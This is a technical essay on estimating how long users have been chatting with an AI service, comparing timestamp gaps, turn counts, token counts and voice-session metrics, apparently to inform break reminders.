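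The one-minute limit also means that a small change in the gap between messages can greatly change the total. An hour of messages sent 55 seconds apart counts as nearly the whole hour, but an hour of messages sent 65 seconds apart counts as about 14 minutes.

This rule can also make message count look like a perfect predictor of active time. When gaps are longer than a minute, the rule calculates active time as 15 seconds times the number of messages, so the two always match. Fifty such messages come to 12.5 minutes, whether they took one hour or five. A safer test also compares the count with session span, and treats a good match with only one of the two as weak evidence.

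Session span can also underestimate duration, though by less, because it stops at the last event and misses any reading after the final reply. The quantum-circuit researchers allowed for a similar gap by adding 15 minutes after a student's last attempt if it had scored zero. They describe their total as an indirect measure, suitable for comparing students and exercises but not for determining how long anyone worked.

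### What can happen during a gap

A ten-minute gap between two timestamps might mean that the user was reading the reply, trying out its advice in another program, or making tea, and the timestamps would be the same in each case.

The length of a reply gives a hint about how much of the gap before the next message the user spent reading. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of public chatbot conversations, users took longer on average to send their next message after a longer reply, as one would expect if they spent part of the gap reading, although the increase levelled off beyond roughly 4,000 to 6,000 characters. This is a pattern across many users, however, and someone who gets a long reply may also put off reading it until later.

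Researchers' labels can make a gap between timestamps seem better understood than it is. *TraceLab* uses "human thinking" for all the time between the previous event and the user's next message, which makes up 92.3 percent of session time. Much of it must be sleep, meetings and other work, since one session in a hundred stayed open for more than 206 hours. When the researchers capped each wait at one hour, the average session length fell from 8.2 hours to 1.8.

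Moderately long gaps are the hardest to classify. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) covers Polis, a website where people vote on each other's opinions, and uses a one-hour cut-off to separate visits. Many participants came back after one to three hours, and the paper acknowledges that these gaps could be long breaks within a single visit.

Parallel threads cause a different error. If a user switches between a recipe thread and a homework thread from 20:00 to 20:30, each thread spans half an hour, and adding them gives an hour of use in 30 minutes. Within either thread, the user also seems idle whenever they are busy in the other. Merging all of a user's events into one timeline before calculating gaps solves both problems.

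Shi and colleagues' data suggest that this matters in practice. The median gap between a household's loads of the same conversation was 13 seconds when the loads were consecutive and about 82 minutes when it loaded another conversation in between. Households may have spent some of those 82 minutes on other conversations. Shi and colleagues treated different conversations as separate sessions, which suited their count of how often ChatGPT use led to a visit to another website, but those sessions would be a poor basis for a daily time limit.

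Merging requires an identifier that stays the same across a user's threads and devices, and many logs lack one. The clickstream panel identified a household by its computer, so it could not include a conversation that continued on a phone. Ruf and Detyniecki had user numbers but no thread identifiers, so they worked out where threads began from the background request that gives each new thread a title. They discarded 493 threads in which the amount of input text did not grow steadily, because the user might have been holding two conversations at once.

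Timestamps are even harder to interpret when software works on its own. In *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), automated agents could send searches in quick parallel bursts, so the researchers considered both timing and whether each search continued the subject of an earlier one. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), researchers asked developers who run several coding assistants at once which sessions they watched and which they skimmed or ignored. A server log can show that four assistants were running, but not which ones the developer was paying attention to.

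A tab left open can badly distort a duration measured from open pages or connections, but not one measured only from message times, because an idle tab sends no messages. *What's in a Session* gives the example of someone who always keeps a news site open in a tab. When the researchers grouped page requests by the links between them, with no time limit, such a visit could last the entire two months of the study.

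### What the user's device can add

The app or web page on the user's device can record some activity that the server does not. It can detect whether the chat is in the foreground (the window or tab in front), which helps distinguish a visible conversation from a forgotten tab. Typing shows that the user is composing a message, which is active time that Phang and colleagues' rule mostly leaves out. Scrolling through a long reply suggests reading.

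Foreground time alone can still be too high. *Activity Frames* (2026) describes a program that regularly records what is on a user's screen. It counts the time from each record to the next, up to 90 seconds, and stops counting altogether when a gap exceeds five minutes. The total includes time spent reading, which produces no keystrokes, but also time when the user was away with the display on. *Activity Frames* suggests comparing the amount of input with the duration. If a user scrolls steadily during 20 minutes of foreground time, they are probably reading, but with no input they could be reading or away.

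These signals reveal a good deal about the user. A record of typing can show when someone hesitated over a message or deleted it, and if it includes the text, it also contains what they decided not to send. To tell whether a user was away or doing other work, a service would need to know what else they were doing. Shi and colleagues could see which websites a household visited in the 15 minutes before and after a ChatGPT session, but only because the panel tracked the household's browsing across the web. That would be a lot of data for a chat service to collect just to time a break reminder.

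Doing the calculation on the device is less intrusive. The app could detect typing, scrolling and foreground changes, add up the active seconds for each turn, and send only the total. The service's operator would still learn roughly when each person was awake and using the app, but would not receive drafts or a record of individual keystrokes.

Asking permission also affects the data. Catledge and Pitkow showed people a consent window before recording their actions, and 63 percent agreed. A service with a similar response would have good activity data for fewer than two-thirds of its users, and those who refused might have different habits.

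## How well turn counts track time

The time from the start of a conversation's first turn to the start of its last is the sum of the gaps between the starts of consecutive turns. A conversation of 41 turns has 40 gaps, so if every gap lasted exactly a minute, the turn count would give the exact elapsed time of 40 minutes. Real gaps vary, and the more they vary, the less accurately a turn count predicts elapsed time.

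Some of the variation in time per turn is chance. A user may send one follow-up after ten seconds and the next after five minutes, and over many turns these differences partly cancel out. But some people are consistently faster than others, and some tasks consistently take longer per turn. The error from these consistent differences remains however long the conversation gets.

### How long people's gaps are

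Most published measurements of gaps between turns come from engineers who run model servers. These engineers have limited memory for storing a conversation's intermediate results, so they want to know how soon the user is likely to send another message that will use those results.

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 hours of requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Alibaba's cloud and identified 57,205 conversations with more than one turn, averaging 3.5 turns each. The gaps between turns clustered around 100 seconds, with an extremely long tail. The paper's chart leaves out the longest quarter of the gaps, which probably account for most of the elapsed time. The researchers acknowledge that their method of piecing conversations together is inaccurate, partly because some conversations extended beyond the 12 hours.

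A conversation of 3.5 turns has only 2.5 gaps, so a single long pause can easily be longer than the others combined. Chance variation in the gaps therefore barely averages out in a typical chat.

In the Alibaba cache study, Wang and colleagues found that users followed up soonest after questions about images, then after ordinary text chat, web searches, and questions about uploaded files, in that order. The researchers suggest that people need longer to work through an answer about a document than a casual reply. Timing also varied with the hour. The pattern between 9 and 10 a.m. closely matched the one between 10 and 11 a.m., but not the one between 3 and 4 a.m. A minutes-per-turn figure measured in office hours could therefore be wrong in the middle of the night, when a break reminder might be most useful.

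The same study found large differences between users in how many turns they took, not in how fast they took them. Most users had similar averages, but the top 10 percent took about nine times as many turns as the average user. The longest conversation had 232 turns. The standard deviation of a user's turn count ranged from 1 to 44, so some users were far less consistent than others. A rule triggered by a high turn count will therefore apply mostly to a small group of heavy users, who may chat at a different pace from everyone else.

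### Fitting a curve to the gaps

In *Not All Tokens Are Worth Caching*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated 19,957 gaps from a two-hour sample that the Alibaba researchers had released. The median gap was 110.6 seconds. One in five was longer than about 6 minutes, one in twenty longer than 19 minutes, and one in a hundred longer than 37 minutes.

A log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted these gaps well. If the median gap is two minutes, a gap of about eight minutes (four times as long) is as common as one of about 30 seconds (a quarter as long). The long gap is six minutes above the median, but the short one is only a minute and a half below it, so long gaps pull the average well above the median. In this sample, the average was about 275 seconds, roughly two and a half times the median.

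The log-scale standard deviation, which measures the width of the bell curve, was 1.25. One standard deviation therefore corresponds to multiplying or dividing the median gap by about 3.5, so roughly two-thirds of the gaps fall between 35 seconds and 7 minutes.

Wang and colleagues had instead used an exponential curve, which has a much thinner tail, and fitted it separately for each type of request and turn number. When Fang and colleagues fitted one exponential curve to the whole sample, it was off by up to 17 percentage points on the share of gaps below a given length, compared with less than 4 for the log-normal. Both groups could be partly right, because a mixture of exponential curves with different averages has a longer tail than a single one.

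The choice of gap distribution affects how much one should trust a turn count. If gaps are independent and exponential, the standard deviation of a 40-gap total is about 16 percent of its average. With the log-normal fitted to the Alibaba sample, the standard deviation is about 31 percent of the average.

Even that figure is probably too low for whole threads, because a two-hour sample cannot contain a gap longer than two hours, and can contain a 90-minute gap only if it began in the first half hour. *ShareChat* follows conversations for longer, and its mean user response time was 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) on ChatGPT and 931 seconds (about 16 minutes) on Grok, even after the researchers trimmed outliers. In Ruf and Detyniecki's office logs, some pauses lasted several days. An average that includes such long pauses may be right for estimating a thread's age, but it would be far too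 high for a single sitting.

*Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (Arif, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the gaps between turns by what the user wanted, using two public collections, ShareChat and WildChat. Users took longer to reply after asking for code than during small talk, and the researchers suggest that users were reading, testing or changing the code. The turn number by itself made little difference. ShareChat's researchers likewise found almost no linear relationship between response time and a turn's position in the conversation. This is encouraging for anyone who has only a turn count, because if the twentieth gap is typically about as long as the second, average elapsed time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of gaps.

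### Adding up 40 gaps

Individual conversations can still differ greatly from that average. For illustration, we can assume a median gap of 60 seconds, a log-scale standard deviation of 1.5, and independent gaps.

- The average gap is 60 × e^(1.5² ÷ 2), or about 185 seconds.
- The standard deviation of one gap is 185 × √(e^(1.5²) − 1), or about 538 seconds.
- The average total for 40 gaps is 40 × 185 seconds, or about 123 minutes.
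- The standard deviation of that total is √40 × 538 seconds, or about 57 minutes.

The last line uses the square root of 40 because long and short gaps partly cancel out. Even so, the standard deviation is 46 percent of the average. Half the totals fall below roughly 110 minutes, and a few very long ones raise the average to 123.

Multiplying 40 by the median gap would give 40 minutes, about a third of the true average, because the median largely ignores the few enormous delays that a total has to include. The median is often the better summary of skewed data, though. Arif and colleagues found that it worked better than the mean for deciding how long to keep a conversation in memory, since those delays distort the mean. They also make the average gap hard to measure. When the researchers used the whole fitted curve instead of the median, their system performed worse, partly because the spread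 and the tail were hard to estimate reliably.

Under the same assumptions, a 30-minute gap is 30 times the median, or about 2.27 standard deviations above it on the log scale (ln 30 ÷ 1.5). Only about 1.2 percent of gaps are longer than that. Over 40 gaps, the chance of at least one such gap is 1 − 0.9883^40, or about 38 percent. These gaps account for about 22 percent of the expected time.

With a 30-minute inactivity cut-off, each of those gaps would start a new session. If none of the 40 gaps exceeds 30 minutes, the total averages 97 minutes with a standard deviation of 25, so the relative spread falls from 46 percent to about 25 percent. Turn counts therefore track the length of a single session considerably better than they track thread age. But someone without timestamps doesn't know which turns belong to the session. There is a 38 percent chance that at least one of the 40 gaps ends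 a session, and the text may not show it.

### Fast users and slow users

If chance were the only source of error, the relative error would shrink as conversations got longer. Quadrupling the number of gaps would halve it, from 46 percent at 40 gaps to 23 percent at 160.

Differences in pace between people don't shrink this way. Suppose one user averages two minutes per gap, another averages four, and a developer assumes three for everyone. After 40 gaps, the developer estimates 120 minutes for both, but the true averages are 80 and 160. After 400 gaps, the estimate is 1,200 minutes, and the true averages are 800 and 1,600. The estimate is still 50 percent too high for the fast user and 25 percent too low for the slow one, because every gap repeats the same error.

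The table adds differences in pace to the earlier example. In both error columns, the gaps pooled across all users have a median of 60 seconds and a log-scale standard deviation of 1.5. In the last column, part of that spread comes from differences between people, and about two-thirds of users have a personal median gap between 36 and 99 seconds. The error is the standard deviation of the total time as a percentage of its average.

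| Gaps | Average total | Error if everyone has the same pace | Error if pace differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 min | 92% | 105% |
| 40 | 2 h 3 min | 46% | 70% |
| 160 | 8 h 13 min | 23% | 58% |
| 640 | 32 h 51 min | 12% | 54% |

The last column comes from the formula √(e^(b²) × (1 + (e^(w²) − 1) ÷ n) − 1), where n is the number of gaps, b is the log-scale standard deviation between people (0.5 here), and w is the one within a single person's gaps (√2 here). As n grows, the term containing w approaches zero, so the error falls toward √(e^(b²) − 1), or 53 percent, but never below it.

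A histogram of everyone's pooled gaps looks the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell which error column applies. Fang and colleagues write that each conversation has its own log-normal curve, but they report only curves fitted to all the conversations in a set of logs together. Their chat sample has only about 2.2 gaps per conversation, too few to fit a curve to each one. Their figure of 1.25 therefore mixes variation within conversations with differences between people and tasks, and the true error for a long conversation is probably higher than the 31 percent calculated from it.

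People probably converse at different paces. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that typing speeds are skewed, with a tail of unusually fast typists. In their simulated conversations, they gave each user a fixed reading speed and a fixed writing speed. Real users also differ in how carefully they read and how often they look away from the screen. A service could remove much of the error from these differences by learning each person's usual pace from timestamps of earlier conversations, but it could probably record the current conversation's times as well.

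### What happened when a chatbot became warmer

A service can also change how turns relate to time by changing how its chatbot talks. Li and colleagues ran their Agnes AI experiment in December 2025. For 18 days, 4,865 randomly chosen users got the warmer personality and the other 4,721 got the more neutral one. Both versions used the same model and differed only in their system prompts.

With the 30-minute cut-off, sessions in each user's single thread averaged 6.9 minutes and about 6.3 turns, which the researchers call "rounds".

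Users spent an average of 17.6 minutes in total over 10.8 rounds, or about 1.6 minutes per round. Dividing 6.9 minutes by 6.3 rounds gives a rate of only 1.1 minutes per round, which is misleading because the researchers calculated the 6.9 minutes by averaging each user's sessions first and then averaging across users. A user with one short session therefore counts as much as a user with twenty long ones. Multiplying a round count by 1.1 would underestimate the total time by about a third.

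The warmer personality raised the number of rounds by 24.2 percent, cumulative duration by 10.6 percent, and the number of sessions by 8.1 percent. Taken at face value, these results mean that minutes per round fell by about 11 percent, so a rate measured on the neutral chatbot would overestimate time on the warmer one by about 12 percent. Because the researchers assigned users at random, differences between the users of each version are unlikely to explain the drop.

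The two percentages come from different regression models, though. The researchers modeled rounds with Poisson regression, which compares average counts, so heavy users have a large influence. They modeled duration with ordinary regression on the logarithm of the minutes, which gives more weight to proportional changes among light users. The percentages could therefore differ even if the average time per round stayed the same.

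A robustness check suggests that this is largely what happened. Using ordinary regression on the untransformed totals, Li and colleagues found that the warmer chatbot added 3.7 minutes and 2.3 rounds per user. The overall averages imply that the neutral group averaged about 15.7 minutes and 9.6 rounds, so these are increases of about 23 and 24 percent, and both groups spent about 1.6 minutes per round. The experiment clearly shows that the chatbot's personality affects how much people chat, but it is weak evidence that personality changes their average pace.

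The stronger evidence against a fixed rate comes from what users wanted. The researchers classified each user's first message as a request to carry out a task, an attempt to socialise, or a search for knowledge. They excluded 494 users whose first message had no clear content.

| Opening message | Users | Average first session | Rounds | Minutes per round | Effect of warmth on rounds | Effect of warmth on duration |
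|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 3,960 | 10.6 min | 6.2 | 1.7 | +0.7% (not significant) | +6.5% (not significant) |
| Socialising | 3,248 | 6.8 min | 6.0 | 1.1 | +16.0% | +10.8% |
| Knowledge | 1,884 | 6.0 min | 4.5 | 1.4 | +15.9% | +17.2% |

People who came with a task and people who came to socialise sent almost the same number of messages, but the task users' sessions lasted more than 50 percent longer. A developer who measured time per message on task users and applied it to socialisers would overestimate their time by about 50 percent. Part of the difference may be time spent waiting for generated files, such as images or slide decks. Task users received an average of 2.2 files in their first session, compared with 0.7 for socialisers.

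The people who most need a break reminder may well be those who come for company. A reminder based on the turn rate of a service's whole user base would tend to interrupt them too early. If the developer raised the turn threshold to correct for this, the reminder would come too late for people working on tasks.

The effects of warmth on duration are harder to interpret. Warmth increased rounds by nearly the same amount for socialisers and knowledge seekers, but increased duration by different amounts. The time per round may have changed differently in the two groups, but the pattern could also be chance, because neither group's effect on duration differed significantly from the effect for task users.

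The gap between the two effects also widened over the 18 days. In the last six days, the warmer chatbot raised rounds by 47.9 percent but duration by only 2.6 percent. The analysis included every user in every six-day period, and with an average of only 1.7 sessions each, many must have been inactive by then and recorded as zeros. The two regression models handle zeros very differently, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that users sped up.

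### When one turn takes hours

In ordinary chat, the user usually spends most of the time between messages reading, thinking and typing. With an agent (a model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly), the software may take up most of that time. If a user asks an agent to fix a program, the whole job is one turn, whether it takes 30 seconds or three hours.

In *SMETRIC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied two hours of traffic from a commercial coding agent on 29 May 2026. Agents sent most of the requests, usually as soon as they had the previous reply and the tool results. About 90 percent of the reuse of stored results came within roughly 100 seconds. A few stored results went unused for hours, probably because a user had left the agent waiting for an answer.

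Fang and colleagues' second set of logs gives a rough idea of how long such work takes. It contains 370 complete runs of Claude Code, with 15,755 intervals between steps, or about 43 per run. The median interval was 8.5 seconds, but the average was about 47 seconds, so an average run lasted about 33 minutes. At that average pace, a run of 230 steps would take three hours. Some runs may include more than one instruction from a person, in which case each turn would be shorter than the whole run.

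For these runs, the estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a turn. Fang and colleagues counted every user-side message sent to the model, including tool results that the software returned automatically. A developer who counted the same way and assumed the average chat gap of 275 seconds would estimate about three and a quarter hours for an average run, which actually took 33 minutes. If the developer counted only what the person typed, and the person typed one instruction, there would be no gaps to count and the estimate would be zero.

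Counting steps and using a rate measured on agents would be better than either, but steps are even less regular than people's messages. The 99th-percentile interval between steps was 53 times the median, compared with 20 times in the chat sample. Tool calls also vary widely in duration. In the figures that *Raincheck* (2026) uses, half the calls took no more than 0.3 seconds, but one in a hundred took about three minutes or more. Calls can also overlap, so adding up their durations doesn't give the length of the run.

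The log-normal curve is less useful here too. It fits most of the Claude Code intervals closely but underestimates the longest 5 percent, so it implies an average of 24 seconds, about half the real figure. A developer using the curve could therefore estimate only half the time that the runs took, even if the fit looked convincing on a chart.

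## How well context length tracks time

In a text chat, context length is usually a worse guide to elapsed time than turn count, even though it distinguishes a one-word reply from a ten-page question and turn count does not. The same number of tokens can take seconds or hours to arrive, depending on where they came from.

### Seconds per token

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang and colleagues set out the basic conversion:

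time = tokens × seconds per token

The user's input and the model's output accumulate at different rates. The output rate is fairly steady on a given service, because the model generates a reply one token at a time and each token takes about the same computation. The researchers assume that any slowdown during a long reply is negligible.

Language models generate tens to hundreds of tokens per second, depending on the model, the hardware and how busy the service is. At 80 tokens per second, a 200-token reply takes 2.5 seconds. A developer can find the rate by timing a few replies, but should measure the delay before the first token separately, since it doesn't depend on the length of the reply. That delay can include work outside the language model. *ServeGen* (Xiang et al.) reports that in Alibaba's logs, downloading, resizing and encoding images took up 75 percent of this delay for half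 of the requests with images.

Token counts track generation time better than any other part of a conversation's length, but generation takes up very little of an ordinary chat. The median gap between turns in the Alibaba chat sample was about 111 seconds, so 2.5 seconds of generation is about 2 percent of the gap.

Most of the rest is the user's time, for which the formula is much less useful. The input rate is the time the user spent preparing a message divided by the number of tokens in it, so calculating it requires already knowing the time that the formula is meant to estimate. The rate also varies enormously. A user who thinks for two minutes and then types a four-token reply takes 30 seconds per token. If the same user then pastes in a 9,000-token document in three seconds, that takes a third of a millisecond per token, which is 90,000 times faster.

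### Typing, reading or pasting 30,000 tokens

Typing speeds fall within a fairly narrow range. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) found an average of about 52 words per minute among 168,000 volunteers copying sentences on a keyboard. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) found an average of about 36 on phones. Both studies measured copying, and people writing their own messages also have to think of what to write, so 40 words per minute is a reasonable and perhaps generous figure for chat. Brysbaert's review *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) found an average of 238 words per minute for silent reading of English non-fiction.

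At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, 30,000 tokens are about 22,500 words.

| How the 30,000 tokens arrived | Time |
|---|---|
| User pastes them | A few seconds |
| Model generates them at 80 tokens per second | 6 min 15 s |
| User reads them at 238 words per minute | 1 h 35 min |
| User types them at 52 words per minute | 7 h 13 min |
| User types them at 40 words per minute | 9 h 23 min |

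In an ordinary chat, the 30,000 tokens might make up 120 turns, each with a 50-token question and a 200-token reply. Typing the question takes 56 seconds at 40 words per minute, generating the reply takes 2.5 seconds, and reading it takes 38 seconds. Without pauses, the conversation takes about 3 hours 13 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds per token. A developer could reasonably use that rate for users who only type short questions and read the answers.

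Context length stops tracking time as soon as someone pastes in a document. In their study of an office chatbot, Ruf and Detyniecki found that some conversations used the maximum of 8,192 tokens from the first message. They suggest that these users wanted to summarize a text or analyze code. For a user who had just arrived, the estimate would be nearly an hour at 0.4 seconds per token, or more than two and a half hours at typing speed.

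### What fills a context

Separating the tokens by source and applying a different rate to each might work better. *Explore the context window* gives an idea of the amounts involved. In it, Anthropic simulates a programmer using Claude Code to fix two problems, with illustrative token counts that total 22,225 before compaction.

| Part of the context | Tokens | What it shows about the user's time |
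|---|---|---|
| Instructions, notes and settings loaded at the start | 7,850 | Nothing, because they are there before the user types |
| Files that Claude read | 6,900 | Almost nothing |
| Claude's explanations, edits and instructions to a helper | 3,480 | Generation time, and reading time if the user read them |
| Search results, test output and the output of a command | 1,980 | Nothing directly |
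| Rules, formatting notices and a saved procedure | 1,510 | Nothing |
| The helper's report | 420 | Very little |
| The user's two written requests | 85 | Typing time |

The user's two requests make up less than half a percent of the total. They contain 22 words, which take about half a minute to type at 40 words per minute. Applying that typing speed to the whole context would give an estimate of almost seven hours.

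The test output also shows why a long wait can add few tokens. It takes up 1,200 tokens in the simulation, and a test suite could produce the same output after a second or an hour. Similarly, Claude hands some research to a helper, a second copy of the model with its own context. The helper reads 6,100 tokens of files but returns only a 420-token result to the main conversation, with a short note of how long it took. The note gives one of the few measured times in the context, though it covers the software's work and not the user's.

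Like files, images and the web pages a chatbot retrieves can add many tokens quickly. One web search can add thousands in a moment. Xiang and colleagues describe one heavy client that sent only images of about 1,200 tokens each. Attaching an image takes a few seconds, but typing 1,200 tokens of text would take more than 22 minutes.

Reasoning causes the opposite problem, because it takes time to generate but may not stay in the context. In the DeepSeek-R1 logs, the hidden reasoning averaged up to four times the length of the answer. At 80 tokens per second, a 200-token answer with 800 tokens of reasoning takes 12.5 seconds to generate, but an estimate from the visible text alone would be 2.5 seconds. On Claude models that discard old reasoning, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes, the next request leaves out those 800 tokens. The output count that comes with each response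 still includes them, so the host can add up those counts instead of relying on context length.

### Why averages don't fix the problem

Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of pasted documents on context length averages out slowly, if at all, over many messages. In their general-purpose workloads, input lengths had heavy tails, meaning that a few inputs were enormously longer than the rest. One such input can outweigh everything else in a conversation. To describe these lengths, the researchers needed a mixture of a log-normal curve and a Pareto curve, which has an even heavier tail.

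Output lengths were much more regular. They followed an exponential distribution in most of the workloads, so the total length of 40 independent replies would have the same 16 percent spread as the total of 40 exponentially distributed gaps.

Input and output lengths were only weakly correlated, so a long context is poor evidence that the model has written a lot. The two also changed independently over the day. For one model, inputs were 13 percent longer on average in the afternoon than at midnight, while outputs were 18 percent shorter. A single rate for converting tokens to time, measured at midnight, would therefore be wrong by the afternoon even if everyone typed and read at the same speed.

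These figures count requests rather than people. For another of the models, 29 of the 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests, and a client could be an application with thousands of users. Some of the longest inputs may come from programs running with no person waiting for a reply. But a developer who sees only token counts can't exclude them either.

### When context length goes down

Truncation drops the oldest messages. If the host removes about as many tokens as each new turn adds, context length can stay almost constant however long the conversation continues.

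Compaction causes larger drops. By default, it starts when the input exceeds 150,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. The host can choose another trigger of at least 50,000 tokens. In a more recent programming guide, Anthropic also describes compaction that the developer's own code controls, for example after every few customer support tickets. Context length then depends partly on how many tickets the agent has handled since the last summary.

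In the Claude Code simulation, compaction reduces the context from 22,225 tokens to 9,125. Of these, 7,400 are reloaded startup material and only 1,725 are the summary of the conversation.

Repeated compaction produces a saw-tooth pattern in context length. For example, an agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and add 2,500 tokens per minute. At 150,000 tokens, the service replaces the conversation with a 10,000-token summary and keeps the instructions.

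| Minutes since the start | Context length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 28 | 80,000 |
| 56 | 150,000, then 20,000 after compaction |
| 80 | 80,000 |
| 108 | 150,000, then 20,000 after compaction |
| 132 | 80,000 |

A context of 80,000 tokens could therefore mean 28, 80 or 132 minutes, even though the agent works at a steady pace. After an hour, the context holds 30,000 tokens, the same as after eight minutes. A summary at the top of the context shows that at least one compaction has happened, but not necessarily how many. OpenAI encrypts the summary it returns, so an outsider can't look there for clues.

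Ordinary text chats rarely reach a first compaction in one sitting. At one 250-token turn per minute, the same conversation would take more than nine hours to get there. Compaction mainly affects agents, conversations with large files and threads that people return to for weeks.

A service can also remove old tool results and keep the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's documentation from late 2025 gives a default trigger of 100,000 tokens, after which the service replaces all but the three most recent tool results with placeholder text. In one example there, a request shrinks from 70,000 tokens to 25,000. The newer *Context editing* adds an option to clear old reasoning and says the service makes these changes just before the prompt reaches the model.

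The host can often correct its count for cleared tokens, because the service reports the original size, the reduced size and the number of tokens cleared. A host can also avoid the saw-tooth pattern by keeping its own running total, adding each new message once and never subtracting. The model doesn't have this total, and neither does anyone who sees only a single request.

New threads instead make context length understate elapsed time. A user may have been talking for two hours when they open a new thread, but its context length will be close to the minimum. That minimum may not be zero, because some products carry over memory. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines of notes from earlier sessions, which come to 680 tokens in the simulation and reflect time spent on another day.

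### Live voice

Speech is the main case where context length tracks time well, because users can't paste it. A minute of recorded speech takes a minute to say, and services convert audio into tokens at a fixed rate.

OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to build voice assistants, counts one token per 100 milliseconds of the user's audio and one per 50 milliseconds of the assistant's, or 600 and 1,200 tokens per minute. Suppose the user speaks for four minutes of a 15-minute call, the assistant speaks for six, and both are silent for five. The user's speech comes to 2,400 tokens and the assistant's to 7,200. Dividing each count by its rate and adding the results gives ten minutes of speech.

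The five minutes of silence add no tokens, because the service normally detects when someone is speaking and filters out the rest. The token count therefore tracks talking time rather than the length of the call. However, OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* describes an optional setting that passes empty audio to the model after a period of silence, in case the detector missed something, and this could add some tokens.

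The developer should count each speaker's tokens separately, because the total of 9,600 could represent anywhere from eight minutes of speech, if only the assistant spoke, to 16, if only the user did. They must also count each piece of audio only once, because the input count for every response includes the earlier audio again.

Context length remains a poor measure even here. The gpt-realtime model accepts at most 28,672 tokens of input. If both sides speak equally long without a pause, they produce 900 tokens per minute and reach that limit in about 32 minutes. The service then drops the oldest messages, although a session can last up to 60 minutes. In the Microsoft support forum post *GPT Realtime maximum session length 30 minutes*, Laurence C (2026) reported that Microsoft's version of the service disconnected callers after half an hour.

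According to Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, the Gemini Live API counts 25 tokens per second for audio and 258 for video. Without compression, it limits sessions to about 15 minutes with audio alone and two minutes with video. The document attributes both limits to the 128,000-token context window, but 15 minutes of audio is only 22,500 tokens, and at that rate the window would take 85 minutes to fill. Text and the model's replies also count, but they would have to use more than four times as many tokens as the user's audio to fill the window in 15 minutes.

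In a Google forum thread titled *Gemini Live API*, a developer reported sessions of 27 and 51 minutes without compression. A 51-minute session would contain 76,500 tokens of audio, which fits easily into the context window. The times come from the calling service's logs, so they may include reconnections. Even so, the documented 15-minute limit doesn't justify assuming that an uncompressed session is under 15 minutes old.

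Google's *Session management with Live API* states that sessions can be of unlimited length when compression is on. By default, compression starts when the context reaches 80 percent of the window and cuts it to 40 percent. For audio alone, the first cut would come after about 68 minutes and later ones every 34 minutes, so context length would again follow a saw-tooth pattern. Google doesn't specify whether silence adds tokens, but its rate is for streamed audio, so an open microphone in a quiet room may well keep adding them.

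Developers don't need to convert tokens to seconds with GPT-Live, a newer OpenAI voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists a price of $0.05 per minute, charged by the second, and the service reports the running total of seconds during the call. That total includes silence, time when the microphone is muted, and time spent waiting for another model to finish a task.

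Context length would be a bad way to estimate elapsed time in GPT-Live. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that when the context is more than 90 percent full, the service switches to a fresh copy of the voice model, which receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history. The call continues without interruption. Turn counts are no better, because GPT-Live doesn't mark where one turn ends and the next begins. LiveKit, which makes software for voice applications, sets the boundaries itself and treats a pause of less than about half a second as part of the same turn.

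| Service | What it counts | During silence | Session limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime API | 10 tokens per second of user speech, 20 of assistant speech | Usually adds nothing | 60 min |
| Gemini Live API | 25 tokens per second of audio, 258 of video | Not specified | 15 min for audio and 2 min with video, or unlimited with compression |
| GPT-Live | Seconds connected | Keeps counting | Has a limit, but the guide doesn't give it |

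In text, 30,000 tokens could take seconds or nine hours, but in audio they correspond to 50 minutes of the user's speech on the Realtime API or 20 minutes of audio on Gemini Live. Neither figure measures whether anyone was paying attention. OpenAI advises developers to close a GPT-Live session when the user goes quiet and start a new one when they return. This keeps idle time out of the total but splits one long visit into several sessions, so a break reminder would have to be based on their combined length.

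### Which token count to use

A developer with a text chat and no timestamps can choose from several token counts. The invented three-day thread from earlier shows how they differ. Each exchange still totals 250 tokens, here split into a 50-token question and a 200-token reply, and the user still pastes in a 9,000-token document on Tuesday.

| Count | Monday (7 active min) | Tuesday (1 active min) | Friday (5 active min) |
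|---|---|---|---|
| Context length when the user leaves | 1,750 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| New tokens, each counted once | 1,750 | 9,250 | 1,000 |
| All tokens processed, including repeated history | 7,000 | 11,000 | 46,500 |
| Tokens the user typed | 350 | 50 | 200 |
| Tokens the model wrote | 1,400 | 200 | 800 |

Total context length is the worst measure for estimating how long a conversation has lasted. It includes text that was there before the user's first message, jumps when the user pastes in a long passage, and falls when the service cuts or summarizes earlier text to make room.

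Cumulative tokens are somewhat better because they never fall, but their usefulness depends on how the developer adds them up. A total taken from the bill usually counts the history again at every turn, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In a plain chat with these message lengths, 20 turns add up to 48,500 input tokens and 40 turns to 197,000, about four times as many for twice the turns. Recounting old history also makes later visits look longer, as happened on Friday. When Ruf and Detyniecki simulated deleting the history after every pause of at least 30 minutes, total input tokens fell by 19.1 percent, although only about 13 percent of threads had such a pause. Counting each token once avoids this problem, but the total still includes Tuesday's document.

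In the table, both the tokens the user typed and the tokens the model wrote follow active time closely, at 40 to 50 per minute for the user and 160 to 200 for the model. The match looks closer than it would in real conversations because every question and reply in the example is the same length. In real conversations, the user's typing is the more direct evidence because it takes the user's time. It is only usable if the app records which text the user typed and which they pasted, since the finished message doesn't show the difference. Without that record, output tokens are the best of the four measures, because users can't inflate them by pasting, replies vary less in length than inputs, and longer replies take longer to read.

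In agent sessions, output tokens mostly reflect the software's work, and the user may be away. Only the tokens the user types require a person to be present, and there may be just 85 of them.

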